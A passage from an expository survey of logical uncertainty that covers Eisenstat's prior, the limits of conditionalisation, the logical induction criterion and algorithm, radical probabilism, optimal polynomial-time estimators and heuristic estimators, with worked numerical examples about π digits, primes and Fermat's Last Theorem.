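3. Let the credence in S be the probability that S turns up somewhere in this sequence. Sooner or later either S or not-S must.
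4. When the agent sees its nth theorem, conditionalise on the claim that this theorem was the nth sentence drawn.

However many theorems the agent has seen, S might be the next sentence drawn unless those theorems contradict it. The same is true of not-S, so while S remains open, the agent's credence in S never falls below μ(S) or rises above 1 − μ(not-S).

A small example with eleven sentences, x and t₁ to t₁₀, shows the difference. One agent treats the sentences as independent tosses of a fair coin. The other uses Eisenstat's method, with equal chances of drawing each sentence or its negation and a negligible chance of drawing anything else. Both then see proofs of "if x then t₁", "if x then t₂", and so on.

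| Implications shown | Credence in x, coin-toss agent | Credence in x, Eisenstat's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Both agents lose confidence in x, since each implication adds a way for x to turn out false. But Eisenstat's agent loses confidence much more slowly, and its probability for x can never fall below the chance of drawing x, which is about 0.045 here.

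The agent updates only by conditionalisation, and its credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody can prove or refute. The limits depend only on which theorems the agent eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting credences are fully coherent and assign probability 1 to each theorem.

This protection is weak for most sentences. The chances add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more, and the lower limit for all the rest is under 0.01. A reader's comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's cartoon version, points out that the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing across almost the whole range. The swings must eventually die out, but this may take a very long time.

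The agent also never suspects that someone is choosing the theorems it sees, even when this is obvious. After a long run of implications of the form "if x then t", it still expects the next theorem to be a random draw from the same fixed distribution. It corrects for selection by assuming one particular selection process, which will usually be the wrong one.

Finally, the agent has to check each new sentence against the earlier ones by truth tables, so it must be omniscient about propositional logic. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that this rules out doubts about hard truth-functional formulas, which people plainly have. The dispatcher's question is of this kind, because one can write "no route is shorter than this one" as a long formula that is a tautology if the claim is true. The post tries to relax the omniscience requirement by letting the agent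 learn which constraints the theorems obey. Its author then found that a learned constraint could exclude both a sentence and its negation, and left the problem open.

### When conditionalising is the right response

Jeffrey considered himself a Bayesian but denied that one should always conditionalise. He proved that conditionalising on E is correct exactly when the new credence in E is 1 and learning E leaves every credence conditional on E unchanged.

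The first condition fails when nobody can say what the evidence was. Jeffrey describes someone who knows that a recording features either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. On hearing the voice, this person becomes 90 per cent sure that it is Gielgud, but cannot state in a sentence what about the sound made them think so. Jeffrey does not consider this irrational. The chess player whose probability drops from 0.7 to 0.4 after looking two moves deeper may likewise have gained only a sense that the attack is weaker than it looked.

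Proofs can easily break the second condition. Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.6 that a conjecture holds for n = 5 given that it holds for n = 4. She then proves it for n = 4 and sees that almost the same argument should work for n = 5. Her credence in the n = 5 case rises to 0.95, whereas conditionalising on the result she proved would give 0.6. She can't conditionalise on the whole argument instead, because she had no credences about it, and so none conditional on it, until she thought of it.

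Demski, however, gives a reason to favour Bayes' rule. An agent planning how to respond to a proof it might find will want to respond by conditionalising, so an agent with any other rule would want to rewrite itself. This assumes that the agent can already conceive of the proof's result and has credences about what would follow from it. Demski too came to have doubts, and *Questioning GLS-Coherence* calls the standard of coherence behind the argument "highly questionable" as a model of limited reasoners.

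Bayes' rule therefore suits calculations whose possible results the agent has listed and weighed beforehand, such as the ten values of a digit or the four rows of a truth table. The case for it is much weaker when thinking gives the agent new ideas, as searching for a proof usually does. An agent can then depart from the rule without being dogmatic or even careless. Logical induction, the leading theory of credences about mathematics, does not use conditionalisation to learn from proofs.

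## Logical induction

Hacking let Savage's gambler keep a credence of 0.1 in each digit by ruling out bettors who know more than the gambler. But a bettor who knows no more than the gambler also misses every mistake the gambler misses. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) limits the bettor's computing time rather than the bettor's knowledge. The bettor may know many things that the agent does not, and may use any strategy that a reasonably fast program can work out. To beat the agent, the bettor must make unlimited profits over time while never risking more than some fixed sum. A logical inductor is an agent that no such bettor can beat.

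Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. They give an algorithm that satisfies the first twelve, and they derive ten of these from the betting condition alone.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Each day the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and must buy or sell shares in it at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a credence of 0.3.

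Theorems come from a deductive process, a program that produces a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians adding computer-checked proofs to a public database. A good agent should have sensible prices for sentences long before they reach the list.

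A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n determines how many shares to buy or sell of each of finitely many sentences, given the prices through day n. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

For example, one trader compares the prices of a sentence A and "not-not-A". It buys shares in the cheaper one and sells the same number in the more expensive one, with the number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If A costs 40 cents and "not-not-A" costs 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share in A and sells a tenth of a share in "not-not-A". The two holdings cancel out whether or not A is true, so the trader gains one cent. Its program doesn't need to estimate whether A is true or contain any information about what A means.

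A strategy must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the trade. Without this rule, there might be no workable prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would profit whatever price the agent set. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones makes no trade at some price in between, and the agent can choose that price.

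Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". A world is still possible on day n if every sentence on that day's list is true in it. The trader's worth in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value its shares would have in that world.

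A trader exploits the market if its worth, taken over all days and all the worlds open on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the sentence reaches the list on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day. On day 9 the sentence is still false in some open worlds, and in those the trader is down $4.50. From day 10 onwards the sentence is true in every open world, so the trader is up $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit.

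A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every open world. If the agent keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase for ever.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. It weakens the Dutch book condition by changing both who may bet and what counts as winning:

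| | Bettors who count | What the bettor must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Dutch book argument | Anyone, including someone who knows every theorem | A certain gain from one set of bets |
| Hacking | Anyone who knows no more than the agent | A gain that is certain given what the agent knows |
| Logical induction | Any strategy that a program can produce in polynomial time | Unlimited gains at limited risk, over endless days |

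### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has four steps:

1. List the traders. No program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it has used the number of steps the polynomial allows. A program that has not finished by then makes no trade that day. Every entry on the list is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader appears somewhere on it.
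2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each whole number of dollars b, make a version that scales down its trades so that it cannot lose more than $b in any world still open. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses anyway, so a large enough cap never affects it.
3. Merge them. Add all the capped traders together, giving trader number k with cap b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Trader k joins on day k, so each day's sum involves only finitely many traders. The weights shrink fast enough that the merged trader can never lose more than $2 in total. If one of the capped traders has unlimited gains, the merged trader has a fixed fraction of those gains, less at most $2, so its gains are also unlimited.
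4. Set prices at which the merged trader gains almost nothing.

The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem. A rule turns any set of prices for the sentences the merged trader deals in into a new set. It adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The rule is continuous because the trades vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can be buying a sentence only if its price is already $1, and selling one only if its price is already $0, so neither trade can make money in any world.

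Suppose there is one sentence and the merged trader has two parts. At a price of p dollars, one part buys 5 × (0.6 − p) shares and the other buys 10 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. At 40 cents, the first part buys one share and the second sells one, so their trades cancel and the price can stay there. If the sentence turns out to be true, the first part gains 60 cents and the second loses the same amount. A trader can make larger bets as its winnings grow, but it stops affecting prices once its losses reach its cap.

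The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. These amounts add up to at most $1 over all days, so the merged trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The deductive process gives the algorithm no information about what sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if one numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic, each day's list amounts to statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". The algorithm can still reach good prices, because some of the traders it runs will profit from whatever patterns these statements contain.

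### Distant digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues apply the criterion to a version of Savage's example. Let the nth sentence be "the digit of π at position A(n, n) is 7", where A is the Ackermann function. On the usual definition, A(1, 1), A(2, 2) and A(3, 3) are 3, 7 and 61, and A(4, 4) is too large to write out in decimal. These sentences are easy to write down, but they soon take far more computation to decide than any efficient trader can do in time.

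The result assumes that these digits look random to every efficient trader. This means that whenever a trader uses an efficient method, which may depend on market prices, to pick infinitely many of the sentences, the fraction of its picks that are true approaches one tenth. Under this assumption, the theorem implies that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

To see why, suppose instead that the price is below 8 cents on infinitely many of these days. A trader can profit as follows:

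1. Buy when the price is below 9 cents, starting with a small fraction of a share and buying more the lower the price is, up to the full amount at 8 cents. This keeps the strategy continuous.
2. Hold at most one share in total in sentences that are still undecided.
3. Check the deductive process for decisions on the earlier sentences, using only as many steps as the day allows. This may reveal a decision late, but it will reveal every decision eventually.
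4. Once earlier sentences have a decision, buy again.

By assumption, about one in ten of the trader's shares pays out. A thousand shares cost at most $90 and pay about $100, so the trader's gains grow without limit as it keeps buying. Without the second rule, the trader might owe more and more in worlds where no undecided digit is a 7. If the price is above 12 cents on infinitely many days, a trader can sell at 11 cents or more and profit in the same way. A logical inductor's prices prevent both strategies from working.

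This gives Savage's gambler a reason to choose 0.1 that does not depend on treating the ten digits alike. If some other fraction of the digits in the sequence were 7s, the prices would approach that fraction instead. The prices for the ten possible digits also eventually add up to about $1, because otherwise a trader could buy or sell one share in each and profit once the digit is known.

However, the trader cannot reuse its money until someone has settled the earlier digits, and after the first few positions, settling a digit takes longer than any computer could run. A market could price every one of these sentences at 50 cents for billions of years and give this trader at most a few chances to profit.

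### What the criterion guarantees

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the lower price and sell it at the higher one, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never having more than 40 cents at risk. The prices of a logical inductor don't allow unlimited gains at bounded risk, so the order in which theorems appear cannot keep a price swinging for ever. A manipulator could do this to the probabilities of the agent that conditionalises on proofs, by choosing which proofs it sees.

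The limit prices are coherent. Every theorem has a limit price of $1 and every refutable sentence $0, and when sentences A and B cannot both be true, the limit price of "A or B" is the sum of their limit prices. This is consistent with the earlier proofs about computable agents, because the computable prices are the daily ones, which are incoherent. Formulas of arithmetic can define the limit prices, but no program can calculate them, which is also true of the functions Mercier and colleagues studied.

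Sentences that the axioms cannot settle have limit prices strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share at under 50 cents, another at under 25 cents, another at under 12.5 cents, and so on, accumulating unlimited shares for less than $1 in total. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there would always be an open world in which every share paid out.

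The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a limit strictly between $0 and $1, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence if it is true. But a logical inductor does become confident about limited versions of it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no contradiction has a proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than f(n)" approaches $1 as n increases.

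A logical inductor's probability for a general claim about the natural numbers may never approach 1, even if each individual case is proved. Haim Gaifman had wanted proofs of every case to lead to certainty about the general claim. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both meet this requirement and have probabilities that converge to coherent values.

Convergence in the limit is a modest achievement, because an agent that priced every sentence at zero until it saw a proof would also eventually price every theorem at $1. The more surprising results concern prices before a proof appears. If an efficient program can list an endless sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

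For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but this cannot be proved in general from the axioms. The only way to prove it for input n is to run the program, which may not finish until long after day n. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. The prices of the three separate outputs also come to add up to about $1, even while nobody can tell which output is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

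Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a qualified sense. If the sentences in a sequence can be listed efficiently, and the fraction that are true among those priced near 80 cents on their own day converges, it converges to somewhere near 80 per cent. The fraction may not converge when the answers depend on one another. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true exactly when that group's own remote digit of π is even. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. But if the group of a million is true, at least 90 per cent of all the sentences up to that point are true, and if the next group is false, at least 90 per cent are then false. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the fraction keeps returning close to the price. If a fast program can find out how earlier predictions turned out before the next one is due,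 the theorem guarantees more, namely that the average error goes to zero.

A logical inductor can have approximately correct credences about its own prices because a price can be so close to a threshold that traders can't tell which side it is on. The program Contrary, from the earlier proof that no computable agent can be coherent about arithmetic, outputs 1 only if the agent's credence that it will is at most 0.5. In a series of similar programs, the nth outputs 1 exactly when the market's price for that result on day n is below 50 cents. As n increases, the price on day n approaches 50 cents. After day n, anyone who has computed that day's price exactly can tell what the program outputs, and the price then goes to $0 or $1.

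Finally, a logical inductor trusts its later prices. For an efficiently listed sequence of sentences, its price for the nth sentence on day n comes to match the price it expects the sentence to have on a given later day. It therefore stops pricing a sentence at 30 cents while expecting a price of 70 cents tomorrow. Roughly, its credence in a sentence, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if the sentence now seems unlikely.

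### Testing it against the requirement

A logical inductor assigns a number to every possible result of a computation. It can also represent the dispatcher's doubt about the shortest route, which neither Garber's agent nor Eisenstat's prior could do, because both require certainty about all truth-functional tautologies. But on any particular day, the numbers are not probabilities. Only finitely many sentences have a number above zero at any time, so the algorithm always assigns zero to infinitely many tautologies. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that on day 17 it might assign 0.12 to "A and B" but only 0.01 to B. Dividing the first by the second would give a conditional credence of 12, so they cap such results at 1.

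The criterion also does not rule out any particular credence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, in any way, yields another logical inductor. An agent could set every price to zero on day 23 and still satisfy the criterion. It could also spend a thousand years assigning a credence of 0.15 to each of the ten possible values of a digit, even though these credences sum to 1.5 instead of 1. The criterion therefore does not determine what Savage's gambler should pay for a ticket tonight.

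The same theorem weakens the charge of dogmatism. An agent that updates by conditionalising can never lower a credence of 1, but a logical inductor can assign a false sentence probability 1 today and 0.05 tomorrow. It sometimes violates Cromwell's rule, but none of its beliefs is immune to all possible evidence.

Logical inductors do not revise their credences by conditionalising, so they do not meet the requirement's demand for revision by Bayes' rule. One can define conditional prices, and the prices conditional on a sentence S, taken every day, form a logical inductor for the original axioms with S added. But the criterion does not require the actual prices, once S is proved, to equal the earlier prices conditional on S. In the algorithm, a new theorem rules out some worlds, which changes how much money the traders have left, and some traders may be programs that look up theorems and bet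 on them. Prices can also change on a day when no theorem appears, because new traders have joined or old ones have had longer to compute.

The guarantees also come without dates. They describe what happens for all large enough n, and n may have to be enormous. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any price below $1, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches together:

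- Search for a proof. If the sentence is a theorem, this search succeeds.
- Search for a missed deadline, meaning a day after the named one on which the price is no higher than the chosen level. If the sentence is not a theorem, its limit price is below $1, so it misses a deadline for some level.

No program can settle this question for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can name such days.

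The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds prices by trying one set after another, and to check each set it has to go through every combination of truth values for the sentences the merged trader deals in. Even if prices went up in steps of one cent, 30 sentences would have more than 10⁶⁰ possible sets of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting observations, which no computer can run but which has inspired practical methods that combine the predictions of many experts. They say experiments are needed to find out whether a small market with simple traders would work well in some limited field.

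One also cannot direct the algorithm towards a question that matters, for example by making it concentrate on sentences related to Goldbach's conjecture. Savage wanted a theory that took into account the effort of thinking, and Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the properties their algorithm lacks.

The criterion nevertheless remains the standard way to state the problem precisely. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using it for programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it cannot act on partial evidence about an unfamiliar opponent. A logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" would provide a graded answer before anyone found a proof. However, the theorems concern infinite sequences of sentences, so they support trusting such prices over a long enough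 series of opponents without guaranteeing anything about the first one.

### Dropping the rule that all learning is conditionalisation

Abram Demski concludes from logical induction that Bayesians should give up conditionalisation as a general rule. This position is called radical probabilism, a term from Richard Jeffrey. Demski uses "dogmatic probabilism" for the opposing view that every rational change of credence is a conditionalisation. This reverses the original charge, which was that agents are dogmatic if they fail to conditionalise.

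The reply has to deal with the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation. Suppose a chess player is about to examine a sacrifice more deeply. The player has credence 0.5 that this will turn up a strong defence, and credence 0.4 that the sacrifice wins if it does. But on finding a defence, the player will in fact move to 0.5 instead of 0.4. A bookmaker who knows this can make three deals:

1. Buy a $1 ticket on a win from the player for 40 cents, with the sale cancelled if no defence turns up.
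2. Sell the player a ticket for 5 cents that pays 10 cents if a defence turns up.
3. If a defence turns up, sell the player a $1 ticket on a win for 50 cents.

The player loses 5 cents whether or not there is a defence. If there is one, the bookmaker gains 10 cents on the two tickets on a win and loses 5 cents on the other ticket. If there is none, the bookmaker keeps the 5 cents.

To be certain of a profit, the bookmaker has to know in advance which way the player will depart from conditionalisation. Suppose the player is equally likely to end up at 0.3 or 0.5 after finding a defence, and nobody can predict which. A bookmaker who buys at 40 cents may then have to sell at 30, so the profit is not certain. The player therefore needs to avoid only predictable departures. The present conditional credence should equal the average of the credences the player may later have, as 0.4 does here. Logical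 inductors come to satisfy a condition of this kind when they trust their later prices.

Demski also argues that conditionalisation depends on an assumption Bayesians seldom state. The assumption is that a coherent agent cannot expect any other credences to do better than its own unless they draw on observations it has not made. An agent that accepts this has no reason to prefer the credences it would reach by thinking for another hour, since thinking provides no new observations. Yet anyone unsure of a calculation should expect to do better after working on it. Someone can follow Bayes' rule in everyday reasoning without accepting the assumption that would justify always following it. Demski thinks a Bayesian who notices this difference can recognise that learning involves more than Bayes' rule.

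One objection is that this leaves very little of Bayesianism. The radical probabilist asks only that agents avoid Dutch books, and a Dutch book is a sign of irrationality only if the bookmaker doesn't have an unfair knowledge advantage. Deciding what is unfair requires an account of what the agent could have known at the time, which is most of what a theory of rational belief should provide. If only what the agent actually knew counts, whoever designs the agent must do the difficult part.

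Logical induction allows exactly the bettors that run in polynomial time. This seems to answer the objection, but the critic asks why that standard is fair. If it is fair because an algorithm exists that meets it, then its justification comes from the discovery of the algorithm, and the betting argument adds no further support.

Demski replies that the criterion came first, and that the algorithm followed soon afterwards from the attempt to satisfy it. The criterion also explains why the algorithm's many good properties belong together. The critic also asks how a generalisation of the standard theory could guarantee that credences converge and become calibrated when the standard theory does not. The critic says that Demski's proofs of this rely on either logical induction or an extra assumption about what the agent would know. Demski leaves open whether other proofs exist, but accepts that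 radical probabilism is only mostly a generalisation, because it adds rationality conditions beyond the probability axioms.

The reply defends the betting idea well, but it does not supply a new rule for revising credences. The ban on predictable changes limits only the average of an agent's possible later credences. Two players who both start at 0.7 could examine the same line of play and move to 0.4 and 0.9 respectively, without either breaking the ban. Conditionalisation would have determined each player's new credence, provided they had listed the possible findings beforehand.

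Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it makes the proofs easier. They say that their method would work equally well with a stricter limit, although the resulting agents would miss more patterns. Suppose traders may use only a number of steps proportional to n, and some regularity in arithmetic takes n² steps to detect. A market built to withstand those traders could meet its standard even if its credences never reflected the regularity. Whether those credences would be irrational depends on how much computing the agent should have done.

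## Estimates for a reasoner with a limited budget

The guarantees for logical inductors concern the long run and do not determine what a reasoner should believe now. Other proposals start from a limit on computing and concern the best estimate a reasoner can make within it. Number theorists have long made estimates of this kind.

Suppose a person without a computer has to bet on whether a whole number near 10^100 is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln(n) whole numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 10^100 is about 230, so the chance is about 0.43 per cent. If the number is odd, the chance doubles, because half of all whole numbers are odd, including every prime above 2. Of any 30 consecutive whole numbers, exactly 8 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so ruling out those factors multiplies the original chance by 30/8.

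| What the person has checked | Chance that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% |
| It is odd | 0.87% |
| It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 1.6% |
| It has no prime factor below 100 | 3.6% |

If a ticket pays $100 when 10^100 + 267 is prime, someone who has only checked that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 should pay about $1.63 for it. The number is the smallest prime above 10^100, so a coherent person would pay the full $100.

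Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives a smaller example. A friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers ten to one that the number is composite. The same arithmetic gives a chance of a little over 20 per cent that it is prime, so the bet is worth taking. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.)

I. J. Good called estimates that change through thinking alone "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that one cannot expect them to obey the probability axioms, although many theories of limited reasoners prescribe probabilities for the outputs of unfinished computations. The estimates in the table are proportions, so they do obey the axioms in one sense.

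### What the average is over

The number on the ticket is fixed, and it is either prime or not. Among numbers of about that size that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, 1.6 per cent are prime. Someone who had drawn a number at random without looking at it, and then heard that it was odd, would move from 0.43 to 0.87 per cent by ordinary conditionalisation. But the person with the ticket can read every digit. To reach 1.6 per cent, they have to set aside everything about the number except its size and whether 2, 3 and 5 divide it, much as Good's Statistician set aside what she knew about π.

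A reasoner who estimates the probability that a number is prime from the share of primes in a class of numbers also has to choose the class. If a friend who collects primes wrote the number down, the share of primes among numbers that friend writes down would be a better guide than the share among all numbers of that size.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argues that one cannot avoid the choice by considering only a single question. The best program for a problem with one input just prints the right answer, which for 10^100 + 267 is "prime". That program is as fast as possible and never wrong, although a person may have no way of knowing that it is the right one. Comparing methods of estimation therefore requires testing them on many questions.

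MacFie suggests scoring methods by their average result over questions as they come up in practice. If methods were judged by their worst result on any question, MacFie points out, the best one would answer 1/2 to everything, unless an exact solution is within reach. An estimate of 1/2 always has a squared penalty of 0.25, and any other estimate risks a higher one. However, a good average score does not protect against questions picked to cause trouble. MacFie cites a result that, unless P = NP, any efficient method of pricing questions about satisfiability, the general form of 3-SAT, lets an efficient buyer profit repeatedly.

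Putting a question into a class does not determine a credence in its answer. Kurt Gödel considered the claim that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not 0. He thought its probability approached 1 as one checked larger and larger n. George Boolos wondered for which n the probability would pass 0.999. MacFie answers that if the claim can be proved or disproved, the best program for any class containing it can store the result as a special case. People do tend to reuse rules of thumb across problems, and one can compare such general methods, but the comparison gives no probability for Gödel's claim.

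### The best estimator in polynomial time

Kosoy's theory, which Kosoy later developed with Alexander Appel, makes the average part of the definition. It starts from a series of probability distributions over questions, one for each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if it runs in polynomial time and, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

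average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. The averages are over questions of size k, and the penalty is de Finetti's. Other versions of the definition change how fast ε must shrink, or let the programs use random bits or a short string of stored advice for each size.

Kosoy motivates the definition with conditional expectation. Suppose someone draws x at random and tells you only y, some partial information about x. Your conditional expectation of f(x) given y is the estimate with the lowest average squared penalty among those that depend only on y. In the prime example, y is the size of the number and its remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5, and the best estimate is 1.6 per cent. Kosoy replaces "depends only on y" with "takes polynomial time to compute", so the estimator sees all of x but has limited time to work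 on it.

Polynomial time, however, is enough to determine whether a number is prime, as Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed in 2002. An optimal polynomial-time estimator for primality therefore almost always gives a probability very close to 0 or 1. The figure of 1.6 per cent suits someone doing mental arithmetic, who has a far smaller budget.

Kosoy's example of real uncertainty uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but no efficient program can reverse. It starts with two random strings of k bits, x and y, and a one-way function F that never gives two strings the same value. The task is to decide, given only y and F(x), whether the number of places where x and y both have a 1 is odd. If x = 1011 and y = 0110, there is one such place, so the answer is yes. F(x) determines x, so y and F(x) together determine the answer, but Kosoy proves that the constant estimate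 1/2 is still optimal. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

Under various technical conditions, optimal estimators behave much like probabilities:

- If an estimator gives a large enough share of the questions a value between 0.7 and 0.8, then between about 70 and 80 per cent of those questions have the answer yes.
- If A and B are never both true, adding an optimal estimator for each gives one for "A or B".
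- Dividing an optimal estimator for "A and B" by one for B gives an optimal estimator for A on questions drawn only from those where B is true, unless B is too rare.
- No efficient program can find a pattern in the estimator's errors.

The third result is the counterpart of the formula for conditional credence. It implies that the estimate for A given B can be well defined even for questions where B is false, when it is hard to discover that B is false. A coherent person could not reason in this way from the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

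The result relates estimators for two collections of questions, but it gives no rule for changing an estimate after an hour's thought. An hour's thought corresponds to a larger budget, which has its own best estimator. MacFie writes p(· | S) for the estimates appropriate to computing resources S, by analogy with credence given evidence. The analogy is loose because no formula like Bayes' rule derives the new estimates from the old ones.

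Suppose that in Savage's problem, for each k, the only question of size k is whether the binary digit of π at position 2^k is a 1. Surprisingly, 1/2 is then not an optimal estimate under this definition. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as both the program that always answers 0 and the program that always answers 1. For each k, one of these programs is exactly right and has no penalty, while an estimate of 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25. An estimator without stored advice can therefore be optimal only if its own penalty shrinks to zero, so it must in effect compute the digits. If no efficient program can do that, the problem has no optimal estimator of this kind. An estimate of 1/2 can be optimal only if each size has many questions, for example if someone picks the position at random from a long stretch of digits.

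Kosoy proves that every problem has an optimal estimator, under a looser condition on ε, when estimators may use advice of a suitable length. In the proof, the advice stores the name of the best short program. A more practical result covers problems where one can efficiently generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator generates a batch of these, runs every short program on them for a limited time, and answers the new question with the program that had the lowest total penalty on the batch. It learns from examples without a prior or conditionalising.

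### Revising an estimate one argument at a time

Mathematicians also make estimates about single questions, without first describing a class. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, trace many such estimates to the rule that a reasoner who has estimates for two quantities and knows of no connection between them should estimate their product by multiplying the two estimates.

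Two numbers near 10^100 that differ by 2 each have a 0.43 per cent chance of being prime, so the rule gives a 0.0019 per cent chance that both are. A reasoner may then notice that if the first is prime, it is odd, so the second is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections of this kind together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. For two numbers that differ by 1, the rule gives the same first estimate, but one of them must be even, so the estimate drops to 0.

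A heuristic estimator would be a program that does this systematically. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, and return a best guess. With no arguments, it would return a default. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

- Its estimate for a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate for aX + bY is a times its estimate for X plus b times its estimate for Y. This is linearity.
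- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate for X from falling below 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate for XY is the product of its estimates for X and Y.

They know of no estimator that has all six. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are complicated quantities, each equal to 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The candidate gives each of the four combinations of values a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2 instead of 1, which violates linearity. A more sophisticated candidate tracks the correlations identified in the arguments, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

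The other properties conflict with a seventh, that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, each with a default estimate of 0. A proof that A = 1 is irrelevant to B and C, so by linearity it must raise the estimate for A + B + C from 0 to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof doubles the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who selects arguments to mislead the reasoner can usually succeed, as the manipulator could with an agent that conditionalises on theorems.

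One worked example is Fermat's Last Theorem. For fourth powers, the question is whether a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers with a ≥ b.

| Latest argument | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Treat being a sum a⁴ + b⁴ and being a fourth power as unrelated | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| A solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution | 1.4% |
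| Both kinds of number are more common at the lower end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The last two arguments are sound, but they move the estimate the wrong way, because there is no solution. Only the second row applies Bayes' rule. The first estimate included a chance of about 0.5 per cent of a solution with a = 6, and ruling this out gives 1 − 0.972/0.995, or 2.3 per cent. The later arguments replace an assumption of independence with a better one. The first estimate included no probability that such assumptions were wrong, so these changes could not come from conditionalising it.

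For cubes, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. But every large solution would have to come from smaller ones, and there are no small ones, so the estimate falls to 0. A Bayesian would need Cromwell's rule to avoid being stuck at 1, whereas a heuristic estimator avoids this because it can revise its estimate in light of new arguments. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that every true mathematical statement has some argument that makes it plausible, in which case Cromwell's rule would not be fundamental in mathematics.

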